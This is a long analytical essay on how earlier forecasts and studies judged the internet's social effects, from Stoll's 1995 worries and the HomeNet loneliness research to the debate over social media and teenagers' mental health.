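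Elon University's database has a category called "Social Withdrawal/Addiction". It includes a passage from Stoll's 1995 book *Silicon Snake Oil*, in which he feared a wave of "computer widows". An audio producer had told him that her husband now spent his evenings on bulletin boards and a computer game. A friend of hers had been going online for three hours a night, and his wife felt ignored, which had become the main rift in their marriage.

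Stoll described two mechanisms. The first was displacement. The husbands in these stories spent evenings online instead of with their wives, so their use also hurt their wives. Second, Stoll thought that electronic contact made people feel close without the effort that builds a close friendship. If so, people could feel that they had company while their friendships weakened. Elon University quotes another passage from the book, in which he says that computers teach people to withdraw. He also asked why both drug addicts and computer enthusiasts are called users.

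These causal chains are plausible, but Stoll's evidence in this passage is two marriages that one acquaintance told him about. The husbands might have been avoiding marriages that were already unhappy, in which case the causation would run the other way.

Stoll's predictions about shopping were much less accurate. His Newsweek essay pointed out that his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month. He wrote that the internet had no trustworthy way to send money and no salespeople. Elsewhere, according to Elon University, he said that an online seller could disappear overnight. This was a fair description of early 1995, but Quartz notes that Amazon opened its online bookshop that July, and that within a decade online retail had permanently changed the economics of physical shops. Payment systems and customer reviews later solved much of the trust problem,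 which Stoll had treated as permanent, much as Preece had treated the supply of errand boys.

Stoll's prediction about shopping and his worry about isolation both came from the belief that people need to meet in person. Shoppers turned out not to need salespeople very much, so his general view of technology deserves little credit. He may still have been right about isolation, since friends may need to meet in person even if shoppers don't need salespeople.

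According to The 1995 Blog (2017), Newsweek later marked up Stoll's essay, rating his claim about the lack of human contact "true", his claim about social isolation "semi-true" and nearly everything else very wrong. Anyone can check the verdict on working from home, which Stoll had scoffed at, by counting the people who do it. The "semi-true" verdict means little until someone measures isolation and shows what caused it.

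Another reason to be cautious about calling Stoll a prophet is that his book contained little about the World Wide Web, which became popular the year the book appeared (WJC, 2018, *Re-reading Clifford Stoll’s 1995 Internet predictions*). Stoll found it easier to fax a handwritten note than to send an e-mail. The husbands in his stories were at desktop computers, playing a game or typing messages on bulletin boards. Crediting him with foreseeing the effects of social media would mean judging his prediction by the outcome without considering how it came about, as in the case of Ogburn's forecast about aircraft and the birth rate.

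### What experts expected in 2004

By 2004 people had ten years of experience with the web. That autumn Elon University and the Pew Internet Project, a research group in Washington, surveyed technology experts and social analysts. Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet I* reports that 1,286 people responded and that about half had been online before 1993. Pew invited selected people and asked them to pass the invitation on, so the sample was not random. Facebook was then seven months old and open only to students at some universities.

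Elon University's *The 2004 Survey* asked whether respondents agreed that by 2014 the internet would make people's social networks far larger, and that this would increase trust in society. 39% agreed, 20% disagreed, 27% chose "I challenge" and 15% did not answer. These figures are hard to interpret because the statement makes two claims, and Pew Research Center notes that many experts accepted only the one about larger networks. Someone who expected more acquaintances but less trust could reasonably have chosen any of the three answers.

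The written comments are more useful. Simson Garfinkel, a computer security expert, expected larger networks of low-trust relationships. He also thought people would choose online acquaintances who agreed with them, which would harden radical views. Brian Reich, who worked on internet campaigns, wrote that the internet encouraged people to stay at home instead of going to a local bar or community centre. The sociologist Barry Wellman disagreed, saying that online contact added to phone calls and meetings rather than replacing them. Neither comment included measurements. Daniel Weiss of Focus on the Family, a Christian organization, predicted that people would know many others superficially, and would hate these developments but be unable to live without them.

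Trust did not rise as predicted. In the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, the share who said that most people can be trusted was about a third in 2006 and slightly lower in 2014. The internet may still have built trust while something else reduced it. The prediction about larger networks is harder to judge because the internet changed what people meant by a network. Alexander Halavais, a communication researcher, pointed out in his answer that he might now count someone he had met once at a conference because he read her blog. He thought heavy internet users would probably report larger networks, but he doubted that this alone was a useful measure.

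The survey also asked where the internet had fallen short of what respondents had expected ten years earlier. In the answers Elon University published, Wellman named electronic democracy and virtual community. Rich Jaroslovsky, a journalist, had hoped that access to other viewpoints would make people more tolerant, but thought it had contributed to polarization. One anonymous respondent wrote that forecasters had been "drastically wrong" about online community. The Pew Research Center summary mentions spam, viruses, unequal access and slow progress in education, health care and civic life, but not loneliness, addiction or mental health. This omission is weak evidence that nobody had noticed such harms, since a question about disappointed hopes invites people to list missing benefits.

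### Optimism around 2010 and the review of 2020

As social media spread, experts still expected the social benefits of internet use to far outweigh the harms over the next decade, according to Anderson and Rainie's *The future of social relations*. Datamation reports that about 85% of the 895 people surveyed agreed that, looking back from 2020, they would see the internet as mostly a positive force in their own social world, while 14% took the opposite view.

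Many of these experts may have been right about their own lives. But they were successful adults in technology and universities describing themselves, so their answers could not reveal much about a thirteen-year-old. Their answers were also a poor way to detect a collective effect, because they could judge only how the internet helped them in a world where nearly everyone they knew already used it.

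In *Predicting the Internet*, Vogels, Rainie and Anderson (2020) revisited eight predictions from these expert surveys and interviewed some of the people who had made them. The predictions had a mixed record. In 2007 and 2008, 56% of experts rejected the idea that the internet would make people much more tolerant by 2020, and few people in 2020 would have disagreed with them. In another survey soon afterwards, 81% agreed that the internet would make people more intelligent.

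That second survey had offered two main scenarios, one in which the internet enhanced intelligence and one in which it did not, and neither mentioned how people would feel. Jamais Cascio, a futurist who had defended the optimistic side, told Vogels and colleagues that he had "entirely missed" the internet's effect on emotion. He and others had seen that the internet would affect the mind, but had assumed this meant intelligence. Experts choosing between two answers about intelligence had little to remind them of what the question left out, like the mechanics who studied an incomplete diagram of a car's faults.

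Christine Boese, who had studied online groups since the 1990s, predicted that the internet would increase polarization. In her account, people gathered with others who shared their views, argued with outsiders and became more extreme. She told Vogels and colleagues that she was still greatly surprised by what followed. Feeds that algorithms tailor to each user had not been a powerful social force in 2007 and 2008, and she had not expected such polarization to take hold in face-to-face life. Boese predicted the direction of the change but not its extent, and her forecast left out at least one step she later thought important. Her interview cannot establish whether the feeds were a main cause.

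### The harms people named and the route they missed

Forecasters in the early 1990s warned of many harms, including unequal access, gambling, spam, censorship and the loss of privacy. Elon University's *The Story Behind the 2004 Survey Questions* finds dozens of entries on surveillance in the larger database. It also quotes Eric Schmidt, then a technology executive at Sun Microsystems, warning in 1995 that a criminal with a computer network could attack a million people at once. According to TIME, the mainstream press of the period fixated on pornography and fraud.

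Many of these harms have a culprit, such as a thief, a censor or a spy, and people had seen most of them before in another form. It may be harder to imagine a harm that comes from millions of people enjoying a product that works as intended. Stoll did name one such harm, isolation. None of the 244 predictions is about teenagers' mood or sleep, although many are about children at school, and nearly all of those are hopeful.

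The later argument over social media is largely about one particular route. A company earns money from advertising, so it wants people's attention for as long as possible. It uses what it knows about each person to choose which posts to show, and people carry the resulting feed everywhere on their phones. Several people described parts of this in the early 1990s:

- The novelist Michael Crichton expected software to pick a front page of twelve stories for him, much like Negroponte's personal newspaper.
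- Esther Dyson, a technology analyst, predicted that companies would give content away to attract attention and then charge for related services.
- Stewart Baker, a lawyer, thought that the greatest threat to privacy would come from what people revealed willingly.
- Marc Porat, a technology executive, described sending a note from one handheld device to another.

Nobody in the catalogue put these parts together. That would have been hard, because even five developments can form 26 different combinations of two or more. Crichton and Negroponte also imagined that the software would serve the reader's interests, and did not consider what would happen if it served a company that earned more when the reader kept looking.

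Justin Hall, an early web diarist, came closest to predicting how advertising based on personal data would affect the way people feel. In a 1995 essay that Elon University quotes, he warned that companies would identify people, target them with personalized messages and manipulate them. He thought people would end up hating both the internet and themselves. But he expected the messages to arrive as mail from products, which would outnumber the mail from people. On later services, advertisements appeared among posts from friends, and many people kept looking because of the friends.

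## The HomeNet study of internet use and loneliness

In 1995, the year Stoll published his worry about computer widows, the social psychologists Robert Kraut and Sara Kiesler and their colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University began collecting the data he lacked. They gave each of 93 Pittsburgh families a computer and free internet access, recorded what family members did online, and asked them about their friends, families and mood. The project, called HomeNet, cost $1.5 million, and its sponsors included Intel, Apple and Hewlett-Packard.

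The researchers expected to find that internet use was good for people. Kiesler had studied e-mail in workplaces, where it seemed to help people take part in their organizations. In a team interview published by the Markle Foundation, Kraut said they had not known whether families would use the internet more like a telephone or a television. Families used it more like a telephone, and teenagers rushed home from school to exchange messages with friends they had seen an hour earlier. Since talking to other people usually improves a person's mood, the heaviest users should have become less lonely.

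*Internet paradox* (1998), the team's first paper on these effects, covers 169 people in 73 of the households during their first one to two years online. Compared with lighter users, heavier users came to talk less with their families, had shrinking social circles, and grew lonelier and more depressed.

Stoll had predicted the direction of this result, unlike the researchers, who knew far more about online communication than he did. One of them, Tridas Mukophadhyay, said he was not surprised to find some negative effects, because a powerful new technology will naturally have unexpected consequences. That expectation was too general to use as a forecast, since it did not specify the consequences.

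### How large the effects were

The effects per hour online were small. *Researchers Find Sad, Lonely World in Cyberspace* (Harmon, 1998) reported that one hour a week online was associated with a rise of 0.03 on a depression scale from 0 to 3 and 0.02 on the loneliness scale. Kiesler said that the harm grew steadily with use rather than starting at a threshold. On that basis, five hours a week would add 0.15 to a person's depression score. If the scale's standard deviation were half a point, that would be an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, which is no longer trivial.

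The textbook chapter *Social Relationships* reports that the average local social circle shrank from 24 people to 23. That average combines heavy and light users, so it doesn't show whether internet use caused the decline. Many of the families had children in high school, and students lose touch with classmates after graduating whether or not they have a computer. The evidence against the internet was that circles shrank more among people who spent more time online.

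The New York Times put the story on its front page on 30 August 1998 under the headline "Sad, Lonely World Discovered in Cyberspace". A sceptical Christian Science Monitor column, *Sad, Lonely World of Internet Users*, listed other headlines, including "Net Growth Fuels Depression" from ABCNews.com. The HomeNet team had not measured the effects of the internet's growth. But the university had encouraged this kind of coverage. In its press release, it announced the "negative potential" of heavy use and suggested that parents move computers out of teenagers' bedrooms.

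Harmon's article was more careful than its headline. In it, Harmon warned that some unmeasured factor might have both increased internet use and reduced social contact. Several of the participants Harmon interviewed were surprised by the findings. Rabbi Alvin Berkun, who went online for a few hours a week to read The Jerusalem Post and write to other rabbis, called it "the opposite of depression", though he added that his wife sometimes resented it.

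The study could easily have missed spillovers like her resentment, because the researchers related each person's mood only to that person's own hours online.

### What the method could rule out

Before going online, the participants answered questions about their loneliness, depression, stress, friends and time with relatives. Software then recorded how many hours each person spent online, how much e-mail they sent and received, and which websites they visited. The participants answered the questions again in May 1997. The researchers used a statistical model to test whether heavy users ended up with worse scores than light users who had started at the same level.

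Suppose two girls both score 2 for loneliness when they get their computers. One then spends an hour a week online and the other spends ten. A year later the first girl still scores 2, but the second scores 2.2. Because they started out equally lonely, earlier loneliness cannot explain the difference. The team also checked whether people who were lonely or depressed at the start went on to use the internet more, and found no sign that they did.

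Kraut told the Markle Foundation that the repeated measurements could rule out loneliness as a cause of internet use. That claim is too strong, because more than a year passed between the two questionnaires. If the second girl quarrelled with her friends in the third month and then went online for company, she would have an ordinary first score, many hours online and a worse second score. Her loneliness would have caused her internet use, and controlling for her first score would not remove this reverse causation. A parent's illness could also confound the result by keeping her at home and online while making her unhappy.

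*Internet Use and Psychological Well-Being*, a later review of work from Kraut's laboratory, is more cautious. It acknowledges that a change in people's satisfaction with their relationships may have increased both their time online and their depression.

Caruso (1998), in *Critics Pick Apart Study on Internet and Depression*, reported harsher objections. Donna Hoffman, a Vanderbilt University professor who edited the journal *Marketing Science*, said she would have rejected the paper. She complained that it had no control group and that the researchers had not selected participants at random.

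The HomeNet team recruited participants through high school journalism programmes and community organizations rather than at random, so they did not represent the US population. Charles Brownstein, a former director at the National Science Foundation, said the findings had no statistical relevance to anyone outside the study. But medical researchers often learn about drugs from volunteers who are not typical patients, and a real effect among these families would be a good reason to look for it elsewhere.

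The lack of a control group was more serious because it weakened the causal claim even within Pittsburgh. Kraut said the team had started with one in 1995 but could not maintain it because its members had little incentive to keep filling in questionnaires.

Only about 31% of American households had a computer in 1994, so it was common not to own one. Zinberg nevertheless called the sample suspect in an October 1998 column, *Bad News From Cyberspace?*, because the participants had not owned computers, and asked who in 1995 did not already have one. The sample was unusual in other ways. Participants had more social contact than most Americans, and so more to lose, while few of their friends and relatives were online to write to. Kraut had recruited people who already knew one another to see whether their relationships changed.

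Many participants are also missing from the results. Zinberg puts the original number at 256, so the 169 in the 1998 paper are about two thirds of them. If the people the internet helped most, or harmed most, were less likely to complete both questionnaires, the paper's averages would be misleading.

### The harms fade

The team questioned the families again in February 1998, when about half had been online for nearly three years and the rest for two. The team published the results in 2002 in *Internet Paradox Revisited*. It covers 208 of the original participants, up from 169 in the first paper, because the team now included anyone who had completed two of the three questionnaires.

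*Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 2001), a draft chapter adapted from the same work, reports that most of the harms had faded. When measured over the whole period, heavier internet use was no longer associated with smaller social circles or less conversation at home. Depression rose with internet use in the first 12 to 18 months but fell with it afterwards. Loneliness also rose with use at first but was later unrelated to it.

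These results do not show that the researchers miscalculated in 1998. In the larger group of 208, depression and loneliness still rose with internet use during the first period, and the two periods differed by more than chance would usually produce.

Stress was the exception, and continued to increase with internet use. Carnegie Mellon News' *New Study Finds Internet Use To Be Less Depressing, But Stressful* (2001) reports two guesses from the team. People may have had more messages to deal with, or complicated tasks such as downloading music may have frustrated them. The researchers tested neither guess, so how internet use increased stress remained at least partly unknown.

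### Extraverts and introverts

*Internet Paradox Revisited* also reports on a new sample of 406 people from households around Pittsburgh that had recently bought a computer or a television. The team followed them for a year from 1998. In general, people who used the internet more did better. Their circles of friends grew more, they saw friends and family more often, and they reported more positive feelings, but stress again rose with use.

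These effects were modest. Kiesler and colleagues report coefficients of 0.12 for the size of the local circle and 0.15 for the distant one. The usual interpretation of the first is that a person whose internet use was one standard deviation higher would have a local circle 0.12 standard deviations larger than expected from its earlier size.

Watching television was the only home activity that declined over the year, and that change was probably fairly harmless. But heavier users also came to know less about Pittsburgh and were less inclined to stay there. Tora Bikson, a scientist at the research institute RAND, had suggested something similar to Harmon in 1998, saying that people might see more of the world online and begin to wonder what they were doing in Pittsburgh. Kraut proposed a different mechanism, in which shallow online friendships replaced close ones.

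The benefits of internet use depended on personality. Extraverts who used the internet more became less lonely and gained self-esteem, while heavier use among introverts was associated with more loneliness and lower self-esteem. The team called this pattern "rich get richer". The opposite pattern would be social compensation, in which shy or isolated people gain most because they can find company online that they lack nearby.

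The evidence for "rich get richer" is weaker than the slogan suggests. The team measured more than twenty outcomes, so even if personality made no difference, about one would be expected to differ between extraverts and introverts at the usual 5% level. Kiesler and colleagues list five that did, all favouring extraverts, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. There was less evidence that people with strong social support also gained more, since support made a difference to only two outcomes, family communication and computer skill.

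Other researchers found signs of social compensation. Science News' *The Social Net* describes a survey, led by the psychologist Katelyn McKenna, of 568 people who posted in online discussion groups. Most had made friends online whom they later telephoned and met, and this was more common among people who found it easier to show their true selves online than elsewhere. But people who hadn't made friends this way may have stopped posting, and a survey of current members would miss them.

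The new HomeNet sample also had a weaker measure of internet use. Kraut had defended the 1998 paper partly because software recorded people's hours online, which people often misreport. For the new sample, the team had to rely on people's own reports. Among the participants who also had automatic records, these reports correlated with the number of recorded sessions at 0.55 after six months and 0.42 after a year. At 0.42, either measure accounts for only about 18% of the variation in the other.

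### The experiment that lost its comparison group

The team had intended to run an experiment on the households that bought computers. It offered free internet service to half of them, chosen at random, and paid the control households $225 instead. But after six months, 84% of the control households had got internet access on their own, compared with 94% of those offered free service.

Suppose that going online raises loneliness by 0.2 standard deviations. If everyone in one group went online and nobody in the other did, a trial with about 400 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With these households, the expected difference between the groups would be only

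0.2 × (0.94 − 0.84) = 0.02 standard deviations.

Detecting a difference one-tenth as large requires a trial with a hundred times as many people, or about 40,000 in each group, because the number needed grows with the square of the reduction. The HomeNet team studied 406 people in all, including those who had bought televisions.

The researchers abandoned the random comparison and combined the two groups. They then related each person's internet use to later changes in mood, as they had in 1998, so a quarrel or an illness could again explain the results. The television buyers still provided some comparison, since only 28% had internet access after six months. But a family that bought a television in 1998 may have differed from one that bought a computer in income, age or curiosity. The team adjusted for which product people had bought, but people had still chosen whether to go online rather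 than being assigned at random.

A comparison group disappears as its members go online, partly because the internet, like the telephone, becomes more useful as more people join. In 1995 a family without e-mail missed little because hardly anyone it knew had it. By 1998 the number of Americans with home internet access had more than quadrupled. A family that had just bought a computer probably had relatives and classmates to write to, and $225 would pay for a connection. The households best suited to the experiment were also the most likely to go online on their own.

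The people who remain offline also become less typical. In 1995 they included most doctors and teachers. Once nearly everyone in those jobs is online, the few who are not may be poorer, older or strongly opposed to the technology, so they are a poor guide to what the others would have been like without it. *Internet Use and Psychological Well-Being* adds that few people in rich countries would agree to give up the internet for long. Researchers can still run experiments when a technology is new, as Kraut did with AI assistants in 2026.

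The HomeNet team had a much better opportunity in 1995, when only 5% of American households had internet access. It could have recruited twice as many families and given half of them computers a year or two later than the rest. Paying 93 control families $225 each to answer questionnaires would have cost about $21,000, or 1.4% of the project's budget, though nobody can know whether the payments would have kept them in the study.

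Even a perfect experiment in 1995 would have measured the effects of an internet that few of the participants' friends used, and that no longer existed by 1998. Researchers face a version of Collingridge's dilemma. They can find a comparison group while a technology is new, but its effects may change as more people adopt it. By the time its use has settled, there may be too few non-users left to form a comparison group.

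### Why the results changed

The researchers considered several explanations for the change between 1997 and 1998. Users may have learned from experience. Rabbi Berkun's daughter Rebecca, who was 17, told Harmon that she had at first spent an hour a day or more online, much of it in teenage chat rooms, but tired of meeting the same type of people. Friends and relatives may also have come online, so that participants could write to people they cared about. Or the internet may have improved, with instant messaging and more useful information. The researchers favoured the last two explanations, writing that the internet may have become "a more hospitable place".

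Following the same families cannot separate these explanations. Each year gave them another year of experience, more friends online and better services, all at the same time. People who first went online in 1998 would provide a partial test, because they had the friends and services of 1998 but no experience. The explanations predict the following:

| Explanation | People online since 1995, seen in 1998 | People new to the internet in 1998 |
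|---|---|---|
| Users learned | Harm fades | Harm at first |
| Friends came online | Harm fades | Little harm |
| Services improved | Harm fades | Little harm |
| The first result was due to chance | No lasting harm | No harm |

The computer buyers had mostly good results, but this is weak evidence against learning because some of them were already experienced users, and the original families included more teenagers, minority households and computer novices. Even a perfect sample of new users could not show whether friends or services made the difference. To find out, researchers would need to compare people who went online in the same year but had different numbers of friends there.

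A later study, *The Impact of Internet use on the Other Side of the Digital Divide*, describes HomeNetToo, a project that gave computers and internet access to 117 adults in a low-income community in the Midwest. Most of them probably had few friends or relatives online. Software recorded their internet use for 16 months, and the researchers found no effect, positive or negative, on their mood or social life.

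If people needed friends online to avoid harm, this group should have suffered. But they averaged only about three e-mails a week and almost never used chat rooms, so online company may have neither helped nor harmed them. The sample was also too small to support the paper's conclusion that internet use had no effect. With 117 people, a simple correlation must reach about 0.18 to be statistically significant, and the benefits among the computer buyers were smaller than that.

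A national survey from Kraut's laboratory weakens the explanation that the internet had become friendlier. The researchers questioned 922 Americans three times over a year, beginning in late 2000. *Internet Use and Psychological Well-Being* reports that greater overall use was again associated with rising depression, even though about half of American homes were online by then.

Writing to friends and family online was associated with falling depression, while meeting strangers online was associated with rising depression. The rise was larger among people who had started with more friends and support. This counts against the "rich get richer" hypothesis but fits displacement, since sociable people have better company to give up.

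The same review describes a later study of 1,927 Facebook users. Personal messages and comments from close friends were associated with better mood and less loneliness, but reading posts that friends had written for everyone was not. Together, these findings make it more plausible that the HomeNet harms faded because friends came online. In 1995 the families could not reach most of the people closest to them by e-mail, so they had to spend much of their time online on other things. But all of this evidence is correlational, and the conditions of 1995 can't be recreated to test the explanation.

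Other surveys of the period gave conflicting results. Science News reports that national surveys by Pew and by researchers at Rutgers University found internet users more sociable than non-users, while a Stanford survey found that people who spent more time online saw less of their friends and family. Norman Nie, who worked on the Stanford survey, pointed out that internet users were younger, richer and better educated, and so tended to be more sociable to begin with.

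Kraut's laboratory found that the same data could support both views. In one survey, people who wrote to a particular friend online also tended to see and phone that friend more. But when the researchers followed the same people over time, greater internet use was associated with a decline in visits to the friend.

### Whether Americans became more isolated

The HomeNet papers compared heavy and light internet users, so they could miss an effect shared by both groups. Other researchers asked whether Americans as a whole had become more isolated since the internet arrived. *Social Isolation in America* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears, 2006) compared answers from the 1985 and 2004 General Social Surveys, which asked people to name those with whom they discussed important matters. The average number named fell from 2.94 to 2.08, according to The Society Pages, and the share who named nobody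 rose from about 10% to 25%.

Pew Research Center's *Social Isolation in America* notes that the three sociologists suggested the internet and mobile phones as a possible cause but did not test the idea. Television, longer working hours and many other things could also have contributed over the 19 years.

It was also uncertain whether the change had happened. In *The 2004 GSS Finding of Shrunken Social Networks* (2009), Fischer argued that it was probably an artifact of the survey. Among people with postgraduate degrees, for example, the share who named nobody rose from 1% to 16%, and other surveys showed no comparable change in Americans' social ties. He suspected that an earlier part of the 2004 interview had affected the answers. McPherson and colleagues accepted that the survey might overstate isolation in 2004, but thought it "extremely unlikely" that there had been no trend.

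Keith Hampton, a sociologist who led a Pew survey in 2008, found that Americans named fewer confidants than in 1985, but the share with nobody to confide in had hardly changed. People who used the internet and mobile phones tended to have larger and more varied networks. This comparison has the same weakness as the surveys around 2000, because sociable people may have more use for a phone. In 2013 the sociologists Anthony Paik and Kenneth Sanchagrin strengthened Fischer's case by showing that some interviewers in 2004 had recorded improbably high numbers of people without confidants. An interviewer could save time by recording no names, since each name led to further questions.

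More recent evidence does show a change in how people spend their time. The World Happiness Report 2025 found that about one in four Americans had eaten all of the previous day's meals alone in 2023, up 53% since 2003. Meals eaten alone are easier to count than confidants, but someone who eats alone may still have close friends. The increase also coincided with more people living alone and, after 2020, working from home, so it cannot show how much the internet contributed.

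## The dispute over teenagers' mental health and social media

The longest argument about the internet's effects is over teenagers. Most researchers in it agree that young people's mental health got worse in many rich countries during the 2010s, but they disagree about how much of the decline social media caused. The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt, and Haidt's research partner Zach Rausch, think it caused a large part. Three other psychologists, Candice Odgers, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, think the evidence is too weak or the effects too small to support that. None of the 244 predictions that Book and Frontani collected was about teenagers' mood, so the dispute began only after the apparent harm had shown up in surveys.

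### What rose, and from when

In the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, an annual US government survey, the share of girls aged 12 to 17 who had suffered a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 12% in 2010 to 23% in 2019. Among boys, it rose from about 4% to 9%. In another government survey, 36% of high school girls said in 2011 that they had felt sad or hopeless almost every day for at least two weeks. That share rose to 47% in 2019, before the pandemic, and 57% in 2021.

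Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, cite PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds, for evidence from other countries. Life satisfaction fell significantly in 40 of 47 countries and territories between 2015 and 2018 and rose significantly only in South Korea. Loneliness at school increased in 34 of 35 countries between 2012 and 2018.

The date when teenagers' mental health began to worsen matters because few teenagers had smartphones before about 2012. Depression among American girls began to climb at about that time, which fits Haidt's account. But the suicide rate among Americans aged 10 to 24 had been rising since 2007. In Britain, adolescents' mental health difficulties have increased steadily for three decades, according to *How do social media use, gaming frequency, and internalizing symptoms* (Cheng, Panayiotou and colleagues, 2025). Social media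 can't have started a rise that began in the 1990s, though it could have prolonged it.

Some of the increase may come from better detection. In 2009 an expert panel that advises American doctors recommended screening adolescents for depression where treatment was available. The economists Adriana Corredor-Waldron and Janet Currie studied hospital records in New Jersey and found that much of the apparent rise in children's suicide-related visits followed new screening advice and changes in how hospitals coded cases, which makes hospital figures an unreliable measure of the size of the change.

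Household surveys avoid this problem because interviewers ask every teenager the same questions, whether or not a doctor has screened them. But the results can still shift if teenagers change how they describe their feelings. The psychologists Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews have suggested that awareness campaigns lead some young people to interpret ordinary distress as a disorder. A girl who would have called herself fed up in 2005 might call herself depressed in 2019. Such changes in description can't explain deaths, however, and the suicide rate among Americans aged 10 to 14 roughly tripled between 2007 and 2018, to about 3 in 100,000. At least part of the American trend is therefore real, but nobody knows exactly how much.

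### The case for a large effect

Twenge brought the trend to wide attention in a 2017 article in The Atlantic. She pointed out that many measures of teenagers' lives had changed direction around the time smartphone ownership among Americans passed 50 percent. A year later, she and her colleagues reported that teenagers who spent more time on screens had more symptoms of depression.

Haidt and Rausch have since developed the fullest version of the argument. They separate the "product safety question", whether social media is safe for a teenager today, from the "historical trends question", whether its spread in the early 2010s was a major cause of the rise in mental illness. They present themselves openly as the prosecution, and offer seven lines of evidence:

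1. Young people report harm. In a Pew survey, 25% of teenage girls said social media hurt their mental health and 50% said it hurt their sleep.
2. Parents, teachers and clinicians report it too. In the same Pew survey, 44% of parents named social media as the worst influence on teenagers' mental health.
3. Company insiders express similar views in private. One researcher at Meta, which owns Instagram, called it a drug and its staff "basically pushers".
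4. Surveys at a single point in time find more depression among heavy users.
5. Studies that follow the same teenagers find that heavy use comes before depression.
6. Randomized experiments find that people feel better after cutting down.
7. Mental health worsened in places soon after fast internet arrived.

The first three lines of evidence are good evidence for harms that a person can observe directly. A 14-year-old knows whether a stranger has sent her a sexual message, and researchers don't need a control group to establish where it came from. But she can't observe what her mood would have been without Instagram, and neither can her parents or a Meta employee. If she is asked how Instagram affects her, her answer may also reflect what she has read about social media. In the Pew survey, 74% of teenagers said social media made them feel more connected to their friends' lives.

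Haidt and Rausch cite company documents in which Meta found that one in three teenage girls said Instagram made their body image issues worse, while 22% said it made them better. Meta has pointed out that it asked only girls who had said they had such issues, so the result, though still worrying, does not describe a third of all girls.

Haidt and Rausch also argue that the direct harms are common enough to affect national statistics. An internal survey found that 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week. They apply this rate to 39 million American social media users aged 10 to 19 and arrive at 5.7 million victims a week. But 13% of 39 million is 5.1 million, and the survey result covers only three of the ten years in that age range. By their own population figure, about 13 million Americans are aged 13 to 15. Even if all of them used Instagram,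 the number of victims would be about 1.7 million a week. That is still an enormous number of children, and the error does little to weaken the case that the product is unsafe.

They ask readers to decide whether harm is more likely than not, as a jury would in a civil trial. They argue that delaying children's accounts to 16 would do little damage if they were wrong, while leaving a real harm in place would do a great deal. This is a reasonable rule for a parent or a legislator, but it can't establish what caused the trend, since people can sensibly act on a 60% chance that something is harmful without knowing whether it is.

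### Thousands of ways to analyse one survey

The most influential evidence on the other side is Orben and Przybylski's 2019 paper, *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*. It addressed the problem that researchers must make many choices before they get a result from any large survey.

A survey with ten questions about well-being gives a researcher 1,023 possible measures, because the researcher can use any one question or average any combination. If the survey also has four questions about technology, and the researcher can choose whether to adjust for family background, there are 1,023 × 4 × 2 = 8,184 possible analyses. Most are defensible. A researcher who tried fifty and published the most striking one could report either a worrying harm or a benefit using data on the same teenagers.

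In a specification-curve analysis, researchers run all the defensible analyses, or a large sample of them, and plot the results in order from most negative to most positive. The middle of the curve shows the typical result, and its steepness shows how much the result depends on the researchers' choices. The researchers then repeat the analyses on data altered so that the two variables have no connection, to see whether chance alone could produce such a curve.

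Orben and Przybylski did this for three surveys of 355,358 adolescents in total, including two surveys that Twenge had used. One survey could be analyzed in more than 600 million ways, of which they ran about 20,000. More technology use typically went with lower well-being, but technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. That is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06, the square root of 0.004.

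For comparison, Orben and Przybylski calculated the same figure for other parts of teenagers' lives. Eating potatoes regularly had nearly as negative an association with well-being as technology use did, and wearing glasses had a more negative one. Potatoes are not a plausible cause of unhappiness, so the comparison shows how easily background differences between families can produce a correlation of this size. They concluded that the association between technology use and well-being was too small to justify a change in policy.

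### What the average hides

Haidt and Rausch reply that such studies combine things that should be examined separately. The 2019 analyses covered watching television and owning a computer as well as social media, boys as well as girls, and general well-being as well as depression. Suppose a survey measures five technologies, and only one is associated with mood, at −0.15. The average association across all five is −0.03, and a reader might conclude that none of them matters.

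They make the same point about a review of 226 studies by the communication researcher Jeff Hancock and colleagues. The review found a correlation of 0.01 between social media use and overall well-being, but 0.13 for depression and 0.18 for anxiety. Twenge, Haidt and two colleagues reanalysed Orben and Przybylski's three surveys, looking only at girls, social media and mental health, and found much larger associations than Orben and Przybylski had.

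Twenge and Haidt also object that some of the 2019 analyses adjusted for how close teenagers were to their parents. If social media harms teenagers partly by damaging that closeness, the adjustment removes some of the harm from the result. But if having distant parents leads teenagers both to go online and to feel low, leaving out the adjustment exaggerates the harm. The survey data can't show which explanation is right.

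Searching through subgroups until a larger number appears is also what specification-curve analysis was meant to stop. The best check is a new set of data, such as the Manchester study by Cheng and colleagues. They are sceptical that social media is a major cause of mental health difficulties, yet among girls aged about 12 or 13 they found a correlation of 0.24 between time on social media and symptoms of anxiety and depression. This corresponds to about 6% of the variation in symptoms, 14 times Orben and Przybylski's upper figure. The correlation was 0.10 among boys, and 0.16 among the same girls two years later. Haidt and Rausch are therefore right that the average hides a larger association in girls, whatever its cause.

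Researchers also disagree about what counts as large. Haidt and Rausch prefer to compare risks. In a British study of 10,904 14-year-olds, those who used social media for five or more hours a day were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who used it for less than one. This sounds far more serious than a correlation of 0.1, but the two can describe the same teenagers. Take 1,000 of them:

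| | Depressed | Not depressed | Share depressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 heavy users | 40 | 160 | 20% |
| 800 other users | 80 | 720 | 10% |

The heavy users have twice the risk of depression, but heavy use explains only 1.5% of the variation in depression (a correlation of 0.12). Most heavy users are not depressed, and most depressed teenagers are not heavy users. If heavy use caused the whole difference in risk, it would account for 20 of the 120 cases. A government would want to prevent those 20 cases, but a doctor would learn very little about a particular child by asking how long she spends online.

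Even official reviews of this literature cite mostly different sources. In *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) compared three prominent reports on social media and adolescent mental health and found that less than 1% of their sources overlapped.

### Whether social media use or low mood comes first

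Odgers made the best-known case against Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation* in a 2024 review in Nature. She argued that where associations over time exist, they suggest reverse causation, meaning that teenagers who already have problems use social media more, or differently. A small study of 397 girls fits her argument (Raudsepp and Kais, 2019, *Longitudinal associations between problematic social media use and depressive symptoms*). Girls with more depressive symptoms at the start went on to develop more compulsive use, but compulsive use at the start did not predict a later change in symptoms.

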